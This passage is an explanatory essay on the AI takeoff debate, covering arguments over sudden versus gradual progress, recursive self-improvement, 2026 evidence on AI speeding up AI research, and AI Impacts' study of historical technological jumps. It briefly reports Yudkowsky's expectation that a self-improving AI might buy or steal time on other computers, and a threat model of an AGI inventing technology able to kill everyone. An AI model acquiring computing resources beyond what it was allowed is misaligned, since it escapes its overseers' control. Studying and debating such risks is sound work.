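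AI Impacts did not treat universality separately. The closest item in its collection concerns payoff thresholds, where gradual technical progress suddenly becomes valuable, as when a slightly better boat can reach the next island. In response, AI Impacts imagined a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Makers whose guns fire at only 100 metres per second would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much per gun to reach that threshold. The gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so value for money would barely jump. AI Impacts was unsure how well the evidence supported this theory. The theory also depends on makers knowing where the threshold is, and nobody knows that for general intelligence.

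Even if jumps in value turned out to be common, AI Impacts would still have wanted a specific reason to expect one from AGI. One reason might be that an economy run by humans could change abruptly once machines became slightly better than them. AI Impacts thought human abilities vary too much for that, but said it would reconsider if humans turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters everywhere.

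A related suggestion is that understanding "clicks", meaning that a mind might pass quickly from understanding very little to understanding nearly everything, because everything in the world is connected. Christiano admitted that he did not yet understand this argument and was unsure it had any merit. This surprised one commenter, who said that their own understanding worked that way. Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's description. He meant that a core of overlapping abilities, trained on a few tasks, would carry over to many others. On that reading, the idea of clicking restates what he had already concluded from human evolution and adds no independent evidence.

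### Brain size

Humans have much larger brains than chimpanzees. If size is the main difference between them, adding hardware to an AI might bring disproportionately large gains. AI Impacts replied that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would be using enormous amounts of it before they reached AGI. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly, perhaps because of a new algorithm. This reply is persuasive, since it assumes only that people buy more of something they can see working. AI Impacts thought the brain-size argument could become compelling if researchers established how strongly brain size affects intelligence or particular skills, and if the answers to its questions about apes and evolution supported the argument.

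A commenter on Christiano's essay proposed a harder comparison, between an average person and the mathematician John von Neumann, who was vastly better at technical work with a brain of roughly the same size. Christiano answered that his reply was somewhat weaker in this case, because evolution had come closer to selecting for technical ability among humans than among chimpanzees. He then tried an analogy with running, in which the gap between an average person and von Neumann might be like making a car go 50% faster. But successive 50% improvements in the land speed record were closer together than he expected, and he conceded that the analogy seemed to undermine his point. An improvement of that size took about eight years for cars, which would mean less than one year for AI if computing improves ten times as fast. Christiano did not put much weight on these figures. Still, progress can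 be continuous and cross the whole range of human ability well within a four-year interval.

### Byrnes's case for a new kind of AI

The success of large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, changed the debate. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AGI modelled on the brain might behave, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models would never become superintelligent. He expected someone to discover a different kind of learning algorithm instead, probably within 5 to 25 years. Once this new AI first did something impressive, he thought, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. That could take up to two years, or almost no time if a single training run produced both the first impressive results and superintelligence. By contrast, Byrnes noted, AIs in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which starts from language models, do millions of person-years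 of research to make the same progress.

Byrnes again used the human brain as evidence. He regarded the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm whose basic unit repeats about 100 million times. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and people with this one design have worked out farming, science and rocketry without further biological changes. He concluded that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers had yet to find. He expected that once they found it, training a system to human level would require about as much hardware as one gaming computer contains. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the takeoff further, but his argument does not depend on it.

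Byrnes expects so short a gap because a brain-like AI would have to build up its understanding from scratch, whereas language models learn mainly by imitating human writing and so quickly gain many human abilities. He argued that a brain-like AI would attract little attention until it could do things that language models could not, and that by then it would have overcome nearly all the obstacles to superintelligence. He compared it to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it superhuman took very little more.

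One objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes conceded that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he named some inventions that could have, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. He argued that a proof could still be simple, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find. He doubted that language models would discover the new algorithm by themselves, since he expected them to remain research aids comparable to Google.

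Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply. He expected weaker versions of any new method to come first, and people to combine them with language models. He thought that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a less efficient system that could automate large parts of AI research. Greenblatt also disputed that a method with a simple core must be quick to develop. He said a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet reaching the current models took many years of work.

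Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with Go. Programs took years to pass through the human range at both chess and Go, and earlier ones that used imitation and human rules of thumb had already become quite good. He estimated that, for AlphaZero, going from a skilled human's level to well beyond the best human's would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expected slower gains once AI in general matched top experts, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, the same improvement in Go, which he put at 5.5 standard deviations, would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

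Byrnes had anticipated part of this. He argued that someone who believes in a smooth takeoff can claim developers would exploit any one advantage, such as speed, size or easy copying, before AI reached human level, but can't claim this of every advantage at once, because something must still be slow enough to hold progress back. He could not see what that would be. Greenblatt suggested efficiency, since the first systems to match human experts might need a thousand times as much computing power as a person's brain uses in a lifetime, and improving the algorithms to close that gap would take a while. Byrnes thought the 100,000 existing neuroscience papers would quickly supply any missing details. In July 2026 he added that the long series of efficiency gains in language models came from their particular reliance on data and computing power, and so was a poor guide to brain-like AI.

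Another commenter used evolution to argue against Byrnes. Evolution could build the brain only through small steps that were each useful, the commenter reasoned, so the brain's algorithm probably contains several separate innovations, perhaps twenty. Developers who found some of them would have a partly working system. The commenter conceded that one innovation might still provide most of the value. Someone else replied that engineers copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until they add the last piece, even though its inventors improved it gradually.

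Greenblatt's candidate is at least a definite answer to Byrnes's challenge, and it matches what has happened with language models. Byrnes can reject it only by assuming that brain-like AI will be different, which nobody can check because nobody has built one. His argument from the brain shows that a better learning algorithm probably exists, but his figure of 0–30 person-years rests on his intuition about how the pieces will fit together.

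The better language models become, the smaller the jump would be when a new method overtook them. Greenblatt noted that the analogy with Go implies that language models will automate a substantial share of human work before the new method beats the best humans. Byrnes expected superintelligence to arrive before world output ever doubled within four years. If language models did cause such a doubling first, a sudden advance like the one he describes would still be a discontinuity, but the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's definition.

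## Whether AI that improves AI would break the trend

Byrnes thought a sudden takeoff could happen without recursive self-improvement, but many earlier proponents of sudden takeoff saw self-improvement as a main reason to expect past trends to break. Christiano agreed that AI improving AI would lead to runaway growth.

In the passage of his 2018 essay that Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten, Christiano objected only to the idea that this growth would come as a jump. He argued that before any AI is great at improving AI, some AI will be mediocre at it. An AI that helps research slightly will come before one that speeds it up significantly, which will come before one that speeds it up radically. On this view, AI would be another, faster step in the long acceleration of economic growth.

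### A loop that speeds up without jumping

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this loop in September 2021. Christiano imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after another six months, and again after three. If the first doubling takes a year, the series looks like this:

| Months from the start | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 |
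| 18 | 4 |
| 21 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 16 |
| 23.25 | 32 |

Each doubling of research speed in this example takes the same amount of research, equal to one year's work at the original speed. Because the field works twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes half as long. The intervals add up to 24 months, at which point the speed would be infinite, so in practice something like a shortage of chips would limit it first. The speed passes through 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the original before reaching 32, but somebody who checked only once a year would find research twice as fast after the first year and unrecognisable after the second.

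Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when the two were improving AI at about the same rate. Progress would then be close to the rate people had already reached, with AI becoming twice as useful in about a year rather than in weeks. He saw no reason for AI to overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He said human culture had similarly overtaken biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution, rather than infinitely fast.

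Yudkowsky asked exactly when in prehistory that had happened, and doubted that anyone could measure AI progress well enough to make such comparisons. Christiano suggested tracking how fast the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how fast results improve at constant spending. Yudkowsky also asked whether a doubling would count if journal editors still took just as long to approve papers. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole field, including its real bottlenecks.

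He did describe one way the loop could start abruptly. People might be unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly start using it. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely in that case.

This example is better evidence for a continuous takeoff than for a slow one. The whole series lasts two years, half the length of the interval in Christiano's test. If AI barely affects the economy until research has sped up several times over, a smooth loop could still fail the test. Christiano acknowledged something similar in 2022. Judging from growth models and past trends, he thought there was a reasonable probability of failing the test, but a very low probability of a takeoff within weeks or by a small team.

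### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky answered the claim about mediocre self-improvement by returning to the Chicago pile, where a reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and keeps growing at 1.001. He thought AI that was mediocre at self-improvement might come just a month, or even an hour, before AI that was great at it.

Alexander found the comparison confusing because a pile loses the neutrons that escape, and AI has no counterpart to that loss. A better training method remains available to everyone who knows it. So in some sense, any AI that can consistently improve itself is already past the threshold. The calculation below shows how much this matters. Its first two columns of figures give the size of the latest generation, starting from 1, which is what counts in a pile. The last two give the total of all generations so far, as if each were a batch of improvements that the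 AI keeps.

| Factor | Latest, after 1,000 generations | Latest, after 10,000 | Total, after 1,000 | Total, after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 1,717 | 22 million |

The total gains of an AI just short of the threshold would therefore reach about a thousand times its first improvement before it stopped improving. For the first thousand rounds, it would stay within a factor of three of the AI just past the threshold. Yudkowsky is right that the two end up vastly different, but the weaker one would still be very useful.

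How quickly they diverge depends on how long a generation lasts, as the Chicago pile shows. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the pile's factor as 1.0006, so the neutrons needed about 1,155 generations to double in number. That took two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, when fission products broke down further. If the pile had reached the same factor without needing the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

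For AI, the equivalent delays would be experiments, training runs and the construction of chip factories. Yudkowsky expected an AI to avoid the longest of them by choosing improvements it could use at once, such as rewriting its software or buying or stealing time on other computers. In 2022, Christiano focused instead on how long each improvement took, because he thought that even very weak systems could have a factor above one.

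### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky used the pile to introduce the question of how much more intelligence an AI gets back when it invests its intelligence in improving itself. He said he did not intend the pile as an argument by analogy. He sketched three possible answers to the question.

If returns are poor, self-improvement stalls. For example, if an AI gains only the base-10 logarithm of the work it puts in, a million units of work bring a gain of 6, and reinvesting those 6 units raises the gain to only 6.0000026. If returns are modest, AI behaves like the existing world economy, which reinvests its output and grows roughly exponentially. Growth then speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work, a view Yudkowsky loosely attributed to Hanson. If returns are large and the AI can reinvest them quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion.

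Yudkowsky favoured the explosion, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* had not taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence did not seem to require exponentially more effort. He also repeated his 2008 objection that past growth had left human brains unchanged. He asked what would happen to Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every 18 months, if the engineers thought a million times faster. Dividing 18 months by a million gives a doubling time of 47 seconds, although Alexander noted that other inputs would limit progress long before that.

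In Alexander's thought experiment, Elon Musk replaces his brain with a computer of exactly the same ability, becomes immortal and works on improving the computer. His first breakthrough takes a year and adds one IQ point. The second might take longer, because he has already used the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now slightly more intelligent. An intelligence explosion requires the gains in intelligence to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Alexander cited research finding that exponentially growing numbers of scientists usually produce discoveries at a constant rate, which suggests that ideas get harder to find quite quickly. But those scientists were not becoming more intelligent, as Musk would be.

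AI Impacts argued that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it might look much like one from outside. It added that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. It therefore wanted either a strong reason to think this loop exceptional or a quantitative model that predicted very fast growth. Yudkowsky's point about brains could be such a reason, because a loop that improves the researchers themselves is unusual. But it doesn't include a growth rate, and there was no detailed model of automated research until Tom Davidson published one in 2023.

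### The 2022 exchange

Some researchers came to think that MIRI had paid far too much attention to self-improvement. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, replied in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) that its staff had been arguing with people who thought AI could never far exceed humans, or that it would exceed them without changing the rate of growth. He said self-improvement was a simple reason to think those people were wrong. He added that self-improvement would not necessarily come first, because the first AGI might be so complicated that it could invent technology capable of killing everyone before it could work out how to improve itself.

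A later reviewer disputed this history. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had planned to build a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself.

In the comments under Soares and Bensinger's post, Christiano described improving AI as one human activity among many, and expected AI to become superhuman at it at roughly the same time as at other work. His rough guess was that AI might surpass people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before surpassing them at AI research. He expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of that research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. He recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to be exceptionally good at programming because humans have no brain region specialised for it. Christiano said that in practice AI was learning to program with the same styles and tools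 as people.

Soares answered that his view did not rest much on self-improvement. He expected a threshold like the one humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, and suspected that he or Yudkowsky had earlier confused this with the threshold for self-improvement. His answer makes the case for a sudden takeoff depend less on AI improving AI and more on whether general intelligence itself arrives suddenly.

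Another commenter tried to combine the two ideas by arguing that language models improve smoothly on average but gain particular abilities abruptly. The first model able to write a useful research paper might therefore have five good ideas where its predecessor had none. Christiano still expected AI to make such advances slightly faster before it made them radically faster.

### Copies and training hardware

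Two other arguments for a jump concern hardware. Once a company has trained an AI, copying it costs almost nothing, so one AGI could soon become thousands. Training also takes far more computing power than running the finished system, and searching for a good design takes even more. A company with enough computing power to develop an AGI therefore has enough to run a great many copies as soon as it is ready.

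AI Impacts replied that the same is true of almost any software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but most of them already have a slightly worse one. Suppose a company finishes training an AI on 10,000 machines, each of which can run one copy. If the machines previously ran an older AI that did nine tenths as much work per copy, the total rises from 9,000 units of work to 10,000. If the older AI could do nothing useful, the total rises from zero to 10,000. The company makes the same number of copies either way, so the size of the jump depends only on how much better the new AI is than the old one.

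AI Impacts therefore held that copying can amplify a discontinuity but can hardly create one. It gave the same answer about training hardware, but less confidently, because it thought it might have missed a stronger version of the argument. This reply holds only if the older AI was nearly as good as the new one at the work that matters. If the older AI could do most office work but could not run a research project, copying a new AI that could would add thousands of researchers at once.

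### Research that AI has partly automated

Alexander's other objection to the chain reaction was that AI had already begun to help with AI research. Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming assistant, had probably made it a little easier, yet superintelligence was clearly not days away. In Astral Codex Ten, he pictured the human labour needed for each breakthrough shrinking to a thousandth of an hour before it reached zero. He doubted that an AI able to do two thirds of groundbreaking research must be able to do all of it, as a defender of sudden takeoff could argue, because interns do much of the work in some laboratories and still need a brilliant professor for certain problems.

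The last human contribution could nevertheless be a bottleneck. If people must do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research can go at most ten times faster, however fast the AI is. Christiano expected that by the time people left the process entirely, they would be adding modest improvements and no longer slowing it down. Yudkowsky thought this poorly described how cars replaced horses or how AI came to play Go without human help. If the human share shrinks gradually, the limit also rises gradually, reaching 100 times when people do a hundredth of the work. The change would be much sharper if one essential task could not be automated until the end.

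By 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of the work. According to Fortune (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Research does not necessarily speed up in proportion to the amount of code written. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, published a more direct estimate. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

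Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reported that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence for this figure. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argued that the research work itself must have become far more than twice as fast. Progress also depends on chips and data, which AI assistance does not directly supply, and good ideas get harder to find.

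The UK's AI Security Institute reported the same month, in its *Technical primer*, that people were still setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue. This is the mediocre stage that Christiano predicted. It is also strong evidence against a possibility Yudkowsky had left open in 2013, that AI might contribute very little to its own improvement until it could do computer science as well as people.

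The length of the next stage is harder to judge. In June, *RSI Is the New AGI* quoted Matthew Barnett, co-founder of MechanizeWork, who expected shortages of data and computing power to be a bottleneck. Mowshowitz wrote in November that METR had observed no such bottleneck, and that a naive extrapolation put full automation less than a year away. A stage that short could be continuous throughout and still leave too little time for the world economy to double over four years first.

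## AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in past technology, 2015–2020

AI Impacts answered several of the arguments for a sudden takeoff by saying that technologies rarely improve in sudden jumps. Since 2015, the group had been gathering evidence on how often such jumps occur. It calls them discontinuities, meaning advances that arrive many years earlier than expected from the past trend.

### The base-rate argument

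In its 2018 collection of arguments, AI Impacts first estimated how likely a large jump would be based only on the fact that AGI is a technology. It then looked for anything about AGI that should raise that estimate.

AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and knew of several other likely ones. Those it had documented involved nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes, and only nuclear weapons seemed very important. None of the special arguments about AGI convinced the group, so it saw no reason to put the chance of a jump in AGI above what it called an "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it considered the question open.

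The count left out some jumps on purpose. When a company makes its first Xootr scooter, the number of Xootr scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress in a day. AI Impacts set such cases aside, along with measures that nobody was trying to improve. (Its example was the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which could soar if one rich person took an interest.)

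Estimating how often technologies jump requires counting the ones that never did as well as the five that did. AI Impacts had not finished that count in 2018, so its description of the rate as "extremely low" was an impression formed partway through the search.

### How the study measured a jump

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly. Some came from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, and Google Images searches for graphs with abrupt rises. Others came from a public bounty, which paid between $50 and $500 for a strong example, according to Discover. The group had not yet examined, or had not finished examining, about fifty of the suggestions when it described its procedure in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

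AI Impacts had to choose what to measure in each case. A new cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, might change how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or how many workers get hurt. The researchers chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They then judged by eye whether earlier progress looked more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and compared each new record with the trend up to that point.

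AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in April 2020, includes a worked example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, but only five have passed:

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years

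The discontinuity is therefore 95 years. Because the calculation subtracts the time that has passed, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress scores zero. For an exponential trend, the researchers compared proportional growth instead. If something that had doubled every 20 years quadruples in one year, it has made 40 years of progress in one, a discontinuity of 39 years.

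*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives suspension bridges as a real example. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken about 130 years at that pace.

The group called a jump of at least ten years moderate and one of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. For example, Christopher Columbus's second Atlantic crossing, in 1493, was so much quicker than his first that it scored 1,465 years. The group did not count this jump as robust, since a second voyage could easily be quicker by chance or because the crew now knew where it was going.

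### What the study found

The finished study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, spread over 20 of the trends, and traced them to 63 events. Ten of these events, described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), produced robust jumps of more than a century. Twelve trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump, and on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

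| Date | Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working transatlantic cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
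| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and military loads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of military loads across the Atlantic | About 500 |
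| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Some of these jumps made little practical difference. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed within weeks. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload because its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggested that such a gun might have been feasible for some time before anybody thought it worth building.

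### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the largest jump in the table and the one people most often compare to AI. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful, as Grace noted in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). She also pointed out that Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to a nuclear pile is about the start of a chain reaction, not this jump, which came mainly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

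AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* shows no sign, however, of a sudden gain in explosive power per dollar. It estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $335 million to build in 2014 prices, or $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

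In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) considered two explanations for gradual progress. The first was that possible projects all get a little cheaper each year and people start each one as soon as it is worth doing, so none waits long enough to become a sudden bargain. But nobody had considered nuclear weapons and rejected them as too expensive. A few years earlier, even physicists generally thought they were impossible. Grace found more support for the second explanation, that people search hard for improvements on the measures they care about most and usually find many small ones.

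That would be reassuring about AI, since people care a lot about what it can do for the money. But cost per ton of explosive may be the wrong measure even for the bomb. Grace noted that one aircraft could deliver a nuclear weapon, while the same explosive power in ordinary bombs needed many aircraft and crews, so the cost of destroying something may have fallen much more abruptly. One reader added that no army could buy the ability to destroy a city at the press of a button by spending the same money on TNT. Similarly, an AI could cost about as much as the workers it replaced and still give its owner an option that no number of workers provides.

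### The transatlantic flight and hidden progress

For about eighty years, passenger liners had crossed the Atlantic slightly faster every few years. Then in June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber in about 16 hours. Their average speed of 106 knots was around four times the liners' record.

Aeroplanes had become fast gradually, though. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners averaged in 1909. Grace calculated that if it could have kept up that speed for the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count in the study. Aeroplanes got much faster over the next sixteen years, but this did not affect the Atlantic record because none could fly far enough. Once one could, all those gains in speed showed up in the record at once.

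The first intercontinental missile was even less likely to be a small advance. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its speed. To cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, it must travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, however gradually rockets had been improving. Grace noted that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this.

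In 2018 AI Impacts discussed a similar argument about AI, which it called "uneven skills". To replace a person at a job, a machine must be good enough at every part of it. By the time its worst skill is adequate, its best may be far above human level. A self-driving car that is safe enough for all roads might be much better than people at noticing cyclists, so cycling could become much safer as soon as such cars are common.

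The group replied that one kind of process often replaces another, so if this effect caused large jumps, they would not be rare. It added that people can usually adopt a machine's strengths before it is ready to take over, as drivers do when a computer navigates for them. The group admitted that this does not work for every strength, since a human driver cannot use a computer's speed of thought while the computer is still unable to drive safely. It said it would reconsider if it learned that it had missed jumps of this kind elsewhere.

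The flight and the missile look like such jumps. An aeroplane could not make ships faster, so its speed did not help anyone cross the ocean until it could fly the whole way. The telegraph also worked on land before anyone laid a cable across the Atlantic. Four of the ten largest jumps therefore involve a threshold that kept a better technology from competing until it was far ahead, which weakens the first of the group's 2018 replies. The second reply still holds wherever an AI can do part of a job and people can do the rest.

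### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its holds were never full, and after years of losses it laid telegraph cables, including the one that caused the 1866 jump.

AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in their size. But the warships had been growing faster and faster, and a hyperbola fitted them better. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the navy's own ships show no jump of more than ten years on that curve. The *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years, depending on whether one measures weight or cargo capacity. The jump could hardly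 have been larger, because the hyperbola reaches infinite size in the late 1860s, whereas nobody actually built a larger ship for about forty years.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere studied the same ship independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and Sempere put the jump at about 40 years because no longer ship appeared until 1899. Sempere also examined travel times around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if travel time had been falling by a constant amount each year, and 27.5 years ahead if it had been falling by a constant proportion.

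The choice of curve matters especially for takeoff because Christiano expected AI to return the economy to hyperbolic growth. His slow takeoff would look like a sharp break from today's steady growth of 3% a year, but like a return to the trend of the previous several thousand years. Even a close fit to past data doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue. The growth of naval ships closely followed a hyperbola until shortly before the date when the curve would have reached infinity.

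### Where the jumps occurred

Jumps often came with a change in the rate of later progress. By Grace's quick count, the rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres, and then five successive pyramids raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century. Grace thought anyone who sees a discontinuity should expect more fast progress soon, though she wanted somebody to check the pattern before relying on it.

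The kind of measure also mattered. AI Impacts distinguished features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to its purpose, such as how much cotton a gin cleans in a day.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years per trend | Jumps of 100+ years per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features, such as the brightness of lamps | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
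| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

This supports Christiano's rule that progress is smooth on whatever people are trying to improve. The history of Atlantic crossings adds a little support, though AI Impacts called it weak evidence. The speed record rose in small steps while shipping companies competed for the title of fastest liner, then rose less smoothly in the age of flight, when fewer people were pursuing it. The table is also fairly weak evidence, because it includes only six measures of product performance, and the three measures closest to overall value, which had no jumps, were the hardest to reconstruct.

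Two of the trends involved AI. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a single rating four years ahead of the trend stands out. The image-recognition program AlexNet was also only a few years ahead of its trend, although the researchers had just two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. They had not examined the claim that DeepMind's AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system.

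AlexNet also shows that an advance can transform a field without counting as a discontinuity, as does the printing press. Book production in western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43, but the jump around the time of the press was not much larger than those in nearby centuries. AI could therefore have large effects on the world even if its progress were smooth.

### Technologies that start high

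The study could measure a jump only where there was earlier progress, so it provided little evidence about entirely new abilities, where some proponents of a sudden takeoff expected the jump to occur. For example, the first roller coaster raised the joy people get from roller coasters from zero to some positive amount. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had built an albatross-sized one before it. AGI might similarly "start high" on something that matters, especially since it would be an unusually new kind of thing and extremely powerful when fully developed.

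AI Impacts replied that if a new ability matters, people will already have been seeking its benefits in other ways. An AGI with a new trait that could revolutionise the economy would also suddenly raise older measures, such as the profit a company can make from given resources. An AGI that started at a high level on anything important would therefore cause an ordinary discontinuity in those measures, and such discontinuities are rare. AI Impacts added that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person, people show that lesser general intelligences can work.

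Nuclear weapons are the best test of this reply. Grace argued in 2015 that their explosive power had to start high, because a device with too little material, or one that blows apart too soon, cannot sustain a chain reaction. A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. Low-grade plutonium would give a "fizzle" of less than a kiloton, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, with the power of about ten tons of TNT. Another reader answered that the Davy Crockett was still very powerful for its weight, and asked whether a weak device would have been any easier to build in the 1940s.

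Whichever reader was right, the first nuclear bombs did start high, and they caused an enormous jump in an older measure, explosive power by weight. AI Impacts was therefore right that the base rate of sudden jumps also covers technologies that start high. But that base rate then includes at least one technology that changed the balance of military power almost as soon as it existed.

Korzekwa, who worked on the study, later looked for patterns in how important technologies arrive. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports as its main finding that the first version is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. Alcock and Brown's first nonstop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save its first patient,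 and the spot of light from the first laser was too faint to photograph for publication. Inventors usually sacrifice everything else to get a device to work at all, so a useful version takes longer.

The atomic bomb was again the clearest exception. Its builders needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and their materials were extremely scarce, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. Korzekwa concluded that the first version of an important AI capability would probably be poor, but that a multi-billion-dollar state project might produce a first version that was already dangerous.

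A poor first version of a technology may not give people much time before a strong one arrives. The brightness of the best artificial lights doubled about every ten years until 1945, and every six months for more than fifteen years after the invention of the laser in 1960. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the invention. Korzekwa also found that experts usually disagreed about what would work until the breakthrough happened, so a weak prototype might not persuade everyone that a strong version was coming. These patterns were impressions rather than statistics, and Korzekwa thought there was a roughly 50% chance that at least one was mostly wrong.

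### How common jumps are

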